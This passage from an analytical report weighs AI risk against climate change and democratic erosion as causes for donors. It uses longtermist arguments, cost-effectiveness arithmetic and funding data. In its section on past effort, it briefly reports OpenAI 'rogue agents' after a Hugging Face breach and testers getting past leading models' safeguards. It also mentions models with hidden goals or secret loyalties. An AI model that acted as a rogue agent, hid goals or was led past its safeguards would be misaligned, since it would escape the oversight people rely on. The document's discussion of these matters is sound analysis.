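| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 million |
| Making AI safe | 100 | 1 trillion |

On the smaller estimate of the number of future people, only AI safety work beats bednets. This is awkward because the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence of what AI safety work achieves, and they list such cost-effectiveness estimates among the weakest points in their case.

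Longtermism doesn't change the order of the existential risks, because it multiplies all of them by the same enormous number. Ord's original estimates made AI 100 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, and that ratio is the same however many people are to come. But harms that humanity can recover from, such as heat deaths and the jailing of journalists, count for very little beside trillions of future lives, so climate change and democratic erosion matter mainly for what they add to the chance of a permanent disaster. AI therefore comes first for most longtermists. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) also considers a broader version that includes improving institutions and moral values, which would leave more room for work on democracy.

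The argument fails if we discount future welfare merely because it comes later. At 1% a year, a death in 100 years counts for 37% of a death today, and the whole future is worth only about 100 years of life at today's level. According to Greaves and MacAskill, nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but only 38% of the specialist economists in one survey did. If advanced AI comes soon, discounting lowers the priority of climate change more than that of AI. At 1%, a catastrophe ten years from now would keep 90% of its weight, while much of the damage from today's emissions will come after 2100.

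Some philosophers also think that we wrong nobody by failing to create happy people. On this view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but not for the trillions who are never born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this weakens the case for stopping asteroids much more than the case for work on AI, because huge numbers of people might live under a bad AI regime, and their lives could go better or worse. Someone who holds this view should worry more about permanent tyranny than about extinction, and so give higher priority to the courts and legislatures that could prevent it.

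### When every century is dangerous

It seems obvious that reducing a danger is more valuable when the danger is greater. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is often wrong for existential risk. If the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to last about

1/*r* centuries

counting the one in which it dies out. Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth and leaves all later risks as they were:

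| Risk in every century | Risk removed this century | Expected future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.2% | 0.02 percentage points | 500 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

The pessimist in the top row removes 100 times as much risk as the optimist in the bottom row, but the future she protects is a hundredth as long.

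The work is still valuable under Thorstad's result, since a tenth of a century is about a billion lives, but AI's advantage over ordinary causes is much smaller. If humanity had five centuries to come, or 50 billion people, the AI spending that Greaves and MacAskill consider would save 0.05 lives per $100 instead of 100 lives. That is only twice as many as bednets save, and a little doubt about the cost estimate would remove the lead. AI would still be a larger existential risk than climate change, but the harm that heat, hunger and repression do now would again affect the ranking.

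Thorstad looks for ways to rescue the longtermist conclusion without giving up the 20% risk. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth rises from 0.1 to 0.5 times the value of the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* future century, which would be an extraordinary achievement, gains 0.56 times that value. Neither is enough, but the conclusion can be rescued by assuming a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but soon falls to almost nothing. If the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 16 times the value of the present century. If it lasts 20 centuries before the same drop, the gain is only 0.4 times that value.

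He doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Future technology will probably be more destructive than ours, and he finds few details to support the hope that humanity will grow wise enough to handle it. However, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. That omission matters a great deal to anyone ranking AI against other threats. The possibility is also an uncomfortable defence of longtermism, because the authority might be the permanent world government that other people fear.

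*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that the risk may not be constant and may be far lower than he assumes. Even a modest chance of safety makes a big difference. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% from the next century on and a 90% chance that it never falls. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 ≈ 105 centuries

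Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would now gain about two centuries, 20 times as much as in the table. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a 10% chance of lasting safety is reasonable, and we have no similar historical case to check that figure against.

### Counting only people alive today

Some people put AI first without giving any weight to future generations, for reasons Carl Shulman explained in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. American government agencies would spend up to about $4 million to save one citizen's life. At that rate, the lives of all Americans are worth roughly $1,300 trillion. If the existential risk is one in six, cutting it by a hundredth of its size would be worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States alone.

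That is a good argument for governments to spend more, but it sets a low bar for a donor, since bednets save a life for $4,000 rather than $4 million. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $100 spent on AI saves 0.008 of the eight billion lives of people alive now, about a third as many as the same amount spent on bednets. The two would save equal numbers if the chance of extinction were about 0.3%.

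The date of a catastrophe also matters, because many people alive today will have died of other causes before one in 2070. Bednets mostly save small children, who may live another 60 years. The next table therefore counts years of life instead of deaths. It assumes that people alive today have between 0 and 80 years left, spread evenly, and that $1 billion still prevents 1% of the risk.

| When extinction would come | Average years lost per person alive today | Chance of extinction at which AI matches bednets |
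|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 0.5% |
| In 20 years | 22.5 | 0.8% |
| In 40 years | 10 | 1.9% |
| In 60 years | 2.5 | 7.5% |

The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38% is too low at every date for spending on AI risk to beat bednets. The AI experts' 3% is high enough if the catastrophe would come within about 48 years. But if $1 billion prevents only a tenth as much of the risk, every figure in the last column rises tenfold, and spending on AI risk beats bednets only for people who expect a substantial chance of disaster quite soon.

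Bednets are a hard standard to meet, and work on climate change or elections might not meet it either. Comparing the size of the threats gives a different picture. The World Health Organization's old projection, updated with the higher recent estimate of heat deaths, comes to about 400,000 climate deaths a year, or 30 million over 75 years. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI kills eight billion people this century also comes to about 30 million expected deaths, while the experts' 3% estimate comes to 240 million, eight times the climate total. These totals include many people not yet born, and the climate total leaves out lives that milder winters will save. Democratic erosion kills far fewer people directly, so it ranks high only for someone who gives weight to lost freedom or expects erosion to cause wars.

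### Tiny probabilities and shaky ones

All of these calculations assume that we should maximise expected value, which means choosing the action with the best results on average. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice that makes many people doubt this rule. One option saves 1,000 lives for certain, and the other has a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives, or a million on average. Following the rule means taking the gamble, even though it will almost certainly save no one and the 1,000 people will die. They think this is one of the most likely ways for their case to fail.

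Refusing such gambles creates a problem too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of bets, each with a very slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before and a much larger prize. Anyone who takes the first bet but rejects the last must at some point turn down a much larger prize because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower. That also seems unreasonable, and philosophers have not found a rule that avoids both problems.

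Most published estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny, but one donor's chance of preventing it is tiny. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. That is larger than the one in a million chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which is enough to make wearing a helmet sensible. By the same arithmetic, $10,000 buys a chance of one in ten billion. A donor who won't act on such odds has a reason to prefer cutting emissions, because each tonne of carbon dioxide almost certainly adds a little to warming. Defending an election is more like AI safety in this respect, because the effort may change nothing unless the result is close.

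Other people object less to small probabilities than to probabilities based on little evidence. Many people offered a prize for drawing a red ball prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, and they still prefer the known urn if the prize is for black. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It seems to favour bednets or climate work over AI safety, but Greaves and MacAskill think it is irrational. They add that an altruist should care about how uncertain the world's future is rather than how uncertain her own contribution is, and that work on existential risk need not make the future more uncertain.

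Distrust of shaky numbers can also push AI up the ranking. A person who uses only the lowest serious estimate might take James Fodor's 0.0005% for AI, which is equivalent to 40,000 deaths, far fewer than climate change will cause. But the same evidence would lead someone who wants protection against the worst believable outcome to put AI first.

Work meant to improve the future can also make it worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who tries to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) raises a similar worry about technical AI safety research, arguing that much of it, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, has made AI more capable without making it safe. If a project has a 55% chance of reducing the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by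 the same amount, its expected benefit is only a tenth of what it would be if the project were certain to reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. They are probably right about the field as a whole, but a donor still needs to ask whether each project is more likely to help than to harm.

### Dividing effort between moral views

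A person who is unsure which moral view is correct could treat the views like uncertain facts and weight each action's value under each view by her confidence in that view. In practice, the view with the largest numbers then determines her choice, even when she is almost sure it is false. If she gives longtermism only a 1% chance of being right, $100 for AI safety is still worth one life on the smaller estimate of the future, or 40 times as much as $100 for bednets.

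She could instead divide her money among the views she finds plausible. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky called this "worldview diversification" when he explained how the foundation Open Philanthropy chose its causes. A large foundation may also do more good this way because the best opportunities in any one field eventually run out. Setting the shares is difficult because there is no agreed way to decide whether a view deserves 10% of a budget or 50%.

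Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is effective altruism's largest funder. Jacobin counts about $840 million in grants from it in 2025, of which about $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) to global health and development. A funder that divides its money like this doesn't need a single ranking of causes. It can put AI first in the part of its budget where it gives weight to future people, and choose between climate, health and democracy separately in the rest.

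### Rights, justice and false precision

Some critics reject the calculation itself. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how AI affects society. They accept that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks. But they object that longtermists multiply a guess about the probability of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, which gives a result no present concern can match. They call this false precision, because the probabilities are expert opinions about something that has never happened.

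This criticism points to a real weakness, since Greaves and MacAskill concede that different assumptions can reverse their result. In one example, they assume 100 trillion future people, a 0.001% risk from AI and a 0.001% reduction in that risk for $1 billion, and AI safety saves only 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They call this combination unreasonable, but Fodor's estimate of the risk is half the one in their example. However, refusing to give a number doesn't avoid guessing, because a government that spends nothing on a danger has also made a judgement about how likely it is.

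Loi and colleagues also object that the calculation favours moral views that add up benefits over those that hold that some rights must never be traded for benefits. The ranking seems neutral because almost everybody agrees that extinction is bad. But a person who thinks that no benefit to others can justify torture will not accept that a large enough future makes today's torture a minor matter.

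Greaves and MacAskill agree that some acts may be wrong however much good they do, but choosing a charity or a career seldom involves such acts. They argue that where no rights are at stake, even people who reject utilitarianism should care about very large benefits. They also warn against dismissing future people on the grounds that our choices affect who will be born. The same reasoning would undermine the case for cutting emissions, because climate policy also changes who is born, and most of the damage it prevents would fall on people who do not yet exist.

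Their answer works better for donors than for governments, which violate rights directly and have duties to their own citizens. A view based on justice would rank the threats by who is responsible for them. Rich countries that have emitted the most carbon dioxide would owe the poor countries that suffer from it more than the death toll alone implies. Citizens whose government jails its critics would have a special duty to resist. The staff of an AI company would have to put the dangers of their own product first.

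Loi and colleagues think longtermists have a further bias, which leads them to neglect the danger of democratic erosion because long chains of causes are hard to model. Violations of human rights can weaken democracy, which makes it harder for countries to cooperate and leaves them unable to deal with existential threats. Loi and colleagues consider this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as AI that pursues the wrong goals. They acknowledge that their claim about bias needs empirical research. Their claim about plausibility needs it too, but it is a fair challenge to anybody who accepts a long chain of reasoning about AI and dismisses one about democratic erosion.

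### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

AlgorithmWatch also thinks speculation about future disasters draws attention and money away from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination by automated systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various harms.

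Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more than existential ones. This is good evidence against the simple idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for immediate harms.

The experiments can't show what happens where attention is limited. Survey respondents can easily say they are worried about two things, but a minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on biased welfare software. A few headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. And because the study compared different worries about AI, it doesn't show whether AI as a whole is drawing attention away from climate change or democracy. Answering that would require records of what parliaments debated and funders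 paid for before and after AI became prominent.

### Who gains when AI comes first

Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 renewed an old suspicion that people who rank AI first stand to gain from it. Shultz (2026) traces the personal ties in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, took part in effective altruism as early as 2008, though both siblings now distance themselves from the movement. People also move between funders and the company. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate of AI risk many people cite, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

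The money may matter more than the friendships. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Shultz reports that some employees plan to give part of their new wealth to groups linked to effective altruism. A charity that hopes for such gifts has a reason to call AI the world's most important problem and to avoid demanding anything that would sharply lower Anthropic's share price.

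The critics want different things. Jacobin argues that AI safety gets too much money, and that much of it pays for conferences and fellowships within a small, privileged circle. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Someone could agree with him and still rank AI first. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, says that people who really believe AI could kill everyone should be ready to give up their other policy preferences to prevent it.

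In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, tells AFP that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, and that global health has received much more money for years. This is consistent with Jacobin's figures, which cover one funder in one year rather than the whole movement. It doesn't rebut the charge of a conflict of interest over AI, because a movement can have one even if it gives most of its money to health. In the same article, Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who was once sceptical, says that nobody would take the danger seriously today without the movement's early work.

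People who worry about AI also criticise Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Some of the movement's opponents have interests of their own. David Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as an adviser to President Trump, and he accuses the movement of running a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to push for regulation. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports the view that the administration's attacks distract from growing public concern about AI.

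A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim with people who don't share it. The superforecasters of 2022, few of whom had been to an effective altruism meetup, also gave AI the largest share of any extra money, so its high ranking does not depend entirely on people with ties to the industry. But they thought extinction much less likely than the experts did, and nobody without a stake in the field has produced a good estimate of how much risk $1 billion would remove. The ties could also affect which AI work gets funded. People at a foundation who are friends with those running an AI company may find it easier to fund research that the company welcomes than a campaign to stop it from training its next model.

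## Comparing where extra work would do most

We can look up how much money a field already gets, but we can't directly observe how much good another dollar or worker would do. We mostly have to guess how much of the danger extra work would remove.

### Why a small field can be a better bet

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* writes scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, as three ratios. Multiplying them gives

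(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

"% solved" and "% more resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. The result holds for every problem because it follows from the definitions, so the algebra alone gives no reason to prefer small fields. For example, if the ten-millionth bednet prevents as many deaths as the first, a dollar spent on bednets does the same good whether donors have already given $1 million or $1 billion.

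Neglectedness matters because most fields have diminishing returns. People tend to do the easiest and most useful work first. Mass immunisation of children is one of the best things a health donor could fund, but governments and large foundations already fund most of it, so a new donor has to look for something else.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on the theory at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. (A forum post, *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, discusses the example.) If the first problem takes one unit of work, the first 14 take about 20 units, the next 14 take 39, and the 14 after that take 77. Each batch costs about twice as much as the last, so each doubling of effort brings roughly the same progress. These are called logarithmic returns:

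total benefit = *k* × ln(*R*) + a constant

benefit of the next dollar = *k* / *R*

Here *R* is the resources already spent, and *k* measures how readily the field turns resources into progress. If two fields have the same *k* and one has received a tenth as much money as the other, the next dollar does ten times as much good in that field.

Cotton-Barratt finds this pattern in real fields. American regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate even though spending on drug research has grown exponentially. But he expects the rule to fail when a field is very new or nearly finished, and he cites a study in which young scientific fields followed a square root instead of a logarithm. Open Philanthropy assumed a gentler curve still when it modelled grants to charities that GiveWell recommends. The choice of curve makes a large difference when one field is 1,000 times the size of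 another and both started with equally good opportunities:

| How the value of the next dollar falls as a field grows | Advantage of the smaller field |
|---|---|
| In proportion to its size (logarithmic returns) | 1,000 times |
| With the square root of its size (young scientific fields) | 32 times |
| With its size to the power 0.375 (Open Philanthropy's model) | 13 times |

The thousandfold advantage that advocates of neglected causes often cite therefore depends on the top row. The second row may suit AI safety better because the field is young.

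No curve of this kind works well for a field that barely exists. Dividing by *R* wrongly implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because developing and distributing a vaccine cost billions.

### How many people work on AI risk

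80,000 Hours has published three counts, which cover different groups: about 1,000 people, a few thousand, and fewer than 10,000.

The lowest figure is meant to cover research on alignment and control, which means making AI systems act as intended and limiting the damage if they don't. It comes from a 2025 estimate of about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, so the number of technical researchers is nearer 600 than 1,000. The estimate covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It includes about 85 technical researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but misses many academics and Chinese groups who study the same problems under other names.

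80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people concentrate on the most important risks from very capable AI, after adjusting for those whose employers don't label their work that way. It also estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide are working to reduce AI risks, but gives no breakdown of that figure. It thinks only tens of people work directly on preventing AI from concentrating power.

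None of these figures measures the rush of interest in 2026, because the only detailed count dates from September 2025. If returns are logarithmic, assuming 10,000 workers instead of 1,000 cuts the estimated value of one more worker by nine-tenths. But even 10,000 is small compared with the millions who work on climate change. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

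### How much money each cause gets

| | Grants and aid per year | Other spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $0.57 billion in 2025, $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Safety research that AI companies pay for |
| Climate change | $6–10 billion in 2024 | About $1.6 trillion in all climate finance |
| Democracy support abroad | About $7 billion (a guess) | Courts, election offices and domestic campaigns |

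The AI figures are totals from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main donors. Funding has more than tripled in a year by these totals, but the true increase is probably smaller. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and $1 billion of the 2026 total is Coefficient Giving's budget for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The 2026 total also includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June.

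These totals leave out what AI companies spend on safety. So does 80,000 Hours' rougher upper estimate of $1 billion a year, which covers only government money and grants. One reason to exclude company spending is that a company that stops its model from deceiving customers is also improving a product. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate work on a problem, then lowers the tractability score if other people's work would solve much of it anyway. This method is consistent as long as the analyst makes that adjustment to tractability.

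Much more money may be coming to AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. One of them, Anthropic's, took place in November. The Associated Press reported that, at the offer price, the pledge by Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion. It also cited an estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what their owners and staff intend to give. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring, and nobody knows which causes they will choose. If a tenth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would have about $5.5 billion a year, and with logarithmic returns the next dollar would do a third as much good as in 2026.

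AI safety may already be shorter of good projects than of money. In September, Coefficient Giving invited people to start new AI safety organisations and offered between $200,000 and more than $200 million each, depending on the stage. If so, a capable founder may contribute far more than you would expect from the field's headcount, and an additional donor may contribute less.

It is fairer to compare climate grants with AI grants than to use the $1.6 trillion figure for climate, which includes loans and investments in wind and solar farms that people expect to make a profit. Comparing that total with AI grants alone, leaving out company spending, makes AI look hundreds of times more neglected. If climate grants were $8 billion in 2025 and have stayed level, they were 14 times as large as AI grants in 2025 but only about four times as large in 2026. AI has therefore lost much of its advantage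 in neglectedness in a year, at least for donors.

The figures for democracy are the weakest. Thomas Carothers estimated in *Democracy Aid at 25* (2015) that governments and foundations spent more than $10 billion a year on supporting democracy abroad. The United States budgeted about $2.9 billion for this in 2024, then cancelled 83% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, in March 2025. If democracy programmes were cut by the same share, about $7.6 billion of the $10 billion would remain. Some European governments have cut aid too, so $7 billion is a reasonable guess.

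A fall in funding from $10 billion to $7 billion would make the next dollar about 1.4 times as valuable, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. But the value of extra money varies widely between groups. A group of exiled journalists that got most of its money from the US government may be about to close, and a donor who keeps it open could do far more good than average.

### What past effort has achieved

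Climate work has the clearest results. Germany and other countries paid generous prices for solar power when it was still expensive, giving manufacturers a reason to build factories and learn to make panels cheaply. The cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Policy and technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7°C, or roughly a fifth. Climate finance has a little more than quadrupled since 2012, when the Climate Policy Initiative put it at $359 billion, so each doubling coincided with a cut of about a tenth in expected warming. Some of that progress would have happened anyway, and future cuts may be harder because steel and farming don't yet have a clean technology comparable to solar panels.

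Democracy support has been tested in randomised trials, which the other two fields mostly lack. In the 2010 Afghan election, Michael Callen and James Long sent letters to randomly chosen polling centres, announcing that researchers would photograph the posted results and compare them with the official count. They report in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015) that the letters reduced the theft of results forms by about 60% and votes for politically powerful candidates by about 25%. Steven Finkel, Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and Mitchell Seligson compared countries in *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (2007) and found that $10 million of American democracy aid was associated with a gain of about a quarter of a point on a 13-point democracy scale.

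That is good evidence that a modest sum can make an election more honest. It is much weaker evidence that donors can stop a determined government from taking over the courts, and it has almost no bearing on a permanent tyranny. Afghanistan's elected government fell to the Taliban in 2021 despite years of aid.

AI safety work has produced rules, tests and investigations. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the most serious risks. California passed a law the same year requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. Outside groups now examine models and incidents. Stan reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving, investigated OpenAI's rogue agents after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

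But nobody knows how much any of these laws or tests has reduced the chance of catastrophe. Even the simpler safeguards can fail. 80,000 Hours cites an October 2025 paper in which human testers got past the safeguards of leading models every time. It also reports that researchers disagree widely about what could work. Some expect companies to solve the problem as they build better systems, while others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think it is practically impossible to solve with current methods and that developers should stop. The field's tractability therefore depends on which view is right and on the type of work. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, another alignment researcher would achieve very little, but another person campaigning for a halt might achieve a lot.

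### A full comparison

Suppose a donor has $10 million to give to one of the three causes. With logarithmic returns,

benefit = *p* × *V* × *k* × ln(1 + extra / current)

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *V* is what would be lost, and *k* is the share of the risk that disappears each time resources grow by a factor of about 2.7. A doubling removes 0.69 × *k*. For AI, *k* is the number on which everything depends, and the published guesses differ.

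Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. Added to $1.85 billion, that gives

*k* = 0.01 / ln(1 + 1/1.85) ≈ 0.02

80,000 Hours finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could lower the risks by 1%, which it equates with saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. Eighty million is 1% of everyone alive, so "1%" must mean one percentage point. If the total risk is 10%, they would remove a tenth of it. If they joined a field of 3,000, this estimate would imply a *k* of about 0.07. If the guess had instead meant 1% *of* a 10% risk, each person would save 800 lives. That is about twice what 80,000 Hours thinks someone could save by earning money and giving it to global health, while 8,000 is about 20 times as many.

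The lower value, 0.02, is the more cautious starting point. For climate, the record of the past decade suggests about 0.1. For preventing permanent tyranny, 0.01 is a pure guess, because no such record exists and most democracy work would do little against a dictatorship built on AI.

| | AI | Climate change | Democratic erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | 3% (AI experts, 2022) | 0.1% (Ord's original estimate) | 0.5% (Caplan's 5% over a thousand years, spread evenly) |
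| What would be lost (*V*) | 8 billion lives | 8 billion lives | 8 billion lives |
| Share of risk removed (*k*) | 0.02 (guess) | 0.1 (guess) | 0.01 (guess) |
| Current money per year | $1.85 billion | $8 billion | $7 billion (guess) |

For AI, the result is

0.03 × 8 billion × 0.02 × ln(1 + 10/1,850) ≈ 26,000 lives

The same $10 million would save about 1,000 lives if spent on climate change and 570 if spent on democracy, where a "life" means one person spared a permanent tyranny. Spent on bednets, it would save about 2,500. Including future generations would not change the order of the three causes.

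Several of these choices favour climate change. Ord now thinks its risk is below 0.1%, and his definition of catastrophe covers more than extinction, which is what the AI experts were estimating. The 0.1 for *k* comes from all climate finance, and applying it to grants assumes that donors can claim the same success with much less money. But the formula also treats one year's spending as all the work a field has ever done, which probably favours democracy more than climate and makes little difference to AI, where most of the money is recent.

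AI's 26-fold lead over climate change is a close call by 80,000 Hours' own scoring system, which puts any gap of three points or fewer in that category. Every two points stand for a factor of ten, so a 26-fold lead is about 2.8 points.

### When the order changes

The next table shows how many lives $10 million would save if some of the inputs were different. The rows that count only deaths this century include, for climate change, both the 30 million ordinary deaths expected over 75 years and the small chance that it kills everyone. For democratic erosion, they use a guess of 20,000 deaths a year, because a tyranny doesn't necessarily kill the people it rules.

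| What changes | AI | Climate change | Democratic erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26,000 | 1,000 | 570 |
| AI risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate | 3,300 | 1,000 | 570 |
| *k* for AI is ten times lower | 2,600 | 1,000 | 570 |
| AI spending is $10 billion a year | 4,800 | 1,000 | 570 |
| Only deaths this century count | 26,000 | 4,700 | 20 |
| Superforecasters' estimate and lower *k* | 330 | 1,000 | 570 |
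| Superforecasters' estimate and only deaths this century | 3,300 | 4,700 | 20 |
| Higher AI spending and only deaths this century | 4,800 | 4,700 | 20 |
| All four changes | 60 | 4,700 | 20 |

AI stays first after any one of the four changes. When two changes are combined, climate change comes first in five of the six possible pairs, and the sixth is practically a tie. Somebody who is moderately sceptical about AI in two of these ways therefore has good reason to work on something else, even if they think the danger is real.

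The lower *k* implies that multiplying AI safety funding by 1,000 would remove only 1.4% of the risk. That seems too pessimistic for a problem that only a few thousand people have worked on, unless one thinks that money can't solve it at all. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is easier to defend, and with rising AI safety budgets it could make extra work on climate change as valuable as extra work on AI safety. That would happen once AI safety spending reached about $6 billion a year, not much more than the field would have if it got a tenth of the expected windfall.

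These reversals also depend on keeping the climate figures unchanged. If we use superforecasters' views on AI, it seems only fair to use them on climate too, and the median in Good Judgment's group was 0.00055%. That cuts the climate result from 1,000 lives to about five, leaving AI far ahead at 3,300. Using the lower *k* as well would put democracy first, but based on one economist's guess about the next thousand years. Replacing the $8 billion of climate grants with the full $1.6 trillion also cuts the climate result to five, so the choice of which money to count matters more than the choice of AI forecast.

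Climate change ranks higher when we count ordinary deaths, because most of the deaths it causes don't depend on a catastrophe. Even using the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from climate change, spending $10 million on climate work would save about 3,700 lives this century. That is more than the same money would save through AI work if the risk of extinction from AI is 0.38%.

### Where the formula misleads

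The most serious difficulty is that the result depends on how narrowly a problem is defined. Suppose 50 people work on AI-enabled power grabs at a cost of $10 million a year, and a donor doubles the field by giving another $10 million. With a 0.5% risk and the same *k* of 0.02, the formula gives about 550,000 lives saved by the donation, 21 times as many as for AI risk in general. Some of that advantage may be real, since such a small field probably has good projects that nobody has taken on. But much of it comes from defining the field narrowly. Lawyers who study military command and engineers who look for hidden goals in models also help to prevent coups, and counting them would shrink the result. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones for this reason, and that people could define a problem to get the answer they want.

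Crowded fields also have neglected areas. Climate research is huge, but few people study how extreme warming might lead to social collapse. Someone who rules out working on climate change because it gets $1.6 trillion could miss a job that only a few dozen people do.

Causes also overlap. A law that protects employees who report a secret loyalty in an AI model reduces AI risk and defends democracy. An analyst comparing the two causes has to count the law under one, which misses some of its value, or under both, which counts some lives twice. For a project like this, it makes more sense to estimate the total effect directly. The inputs to the comparison overlap too. Advanced AI makes Caplan's permanent world government more likely, so part of its 0.5% belongs to the AI problem.

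The formula also applies when *k* is negative, as when a project speeds up a dangerous technology or discredits a good policy. Such a project does more harm in a small field, because there are fewer people to correct the mistake. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly funds work against AI risk, set up a panel of nine outside organisations in 2026 to advise on grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. The fund consulted the panel on 30 to 35 proposals in a year when it recommended 115 grants.

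Finally, precise arithmetic can make an opinion look more objective than it is. Somebody who already favours AI can choose a *k* of 0.07 and get 91,000 lives, while a sceptic can choose 0.002 and get 2,600, and no experiment will show either of them to be wrong. One safeguard is to write down a range for *k* before working out the answer. 80,000 Hours also recommends using plenty of common sense, and it doesn't believe its own scores, which imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others.

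## Choosing a cause as an individual

Most people have one job at a time, so they can't divide their work among the three causes as easily as a donor can divide a gift. Their skills also differ, so the cause in which an average worker would do the most good may not be the best one for a particular person. Surveys show, however, that few people start from this kind of calculation when they choose.

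### What effective altruists choose

In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, about 1,850 people rated how much of the available resources each cause should get, on a five-step scale from none to "top priority". AI risk was a top priority for 35% of them, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. About 35% put climate change at or near the top, while 38% thought it should get only some resources or none. The results do not list democratic erosion among the causes.

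People highly involved in the movement rated AI higher, and climate change lower, than those less involved. Women and non-binary people rated climate change higher than men did. Respondents who thought effects on the very long-term future matter most also tended to favour AI over climate change. However, average agreement with that view fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while AI's rating rose, so growing support for longtermism can't explain the rise.

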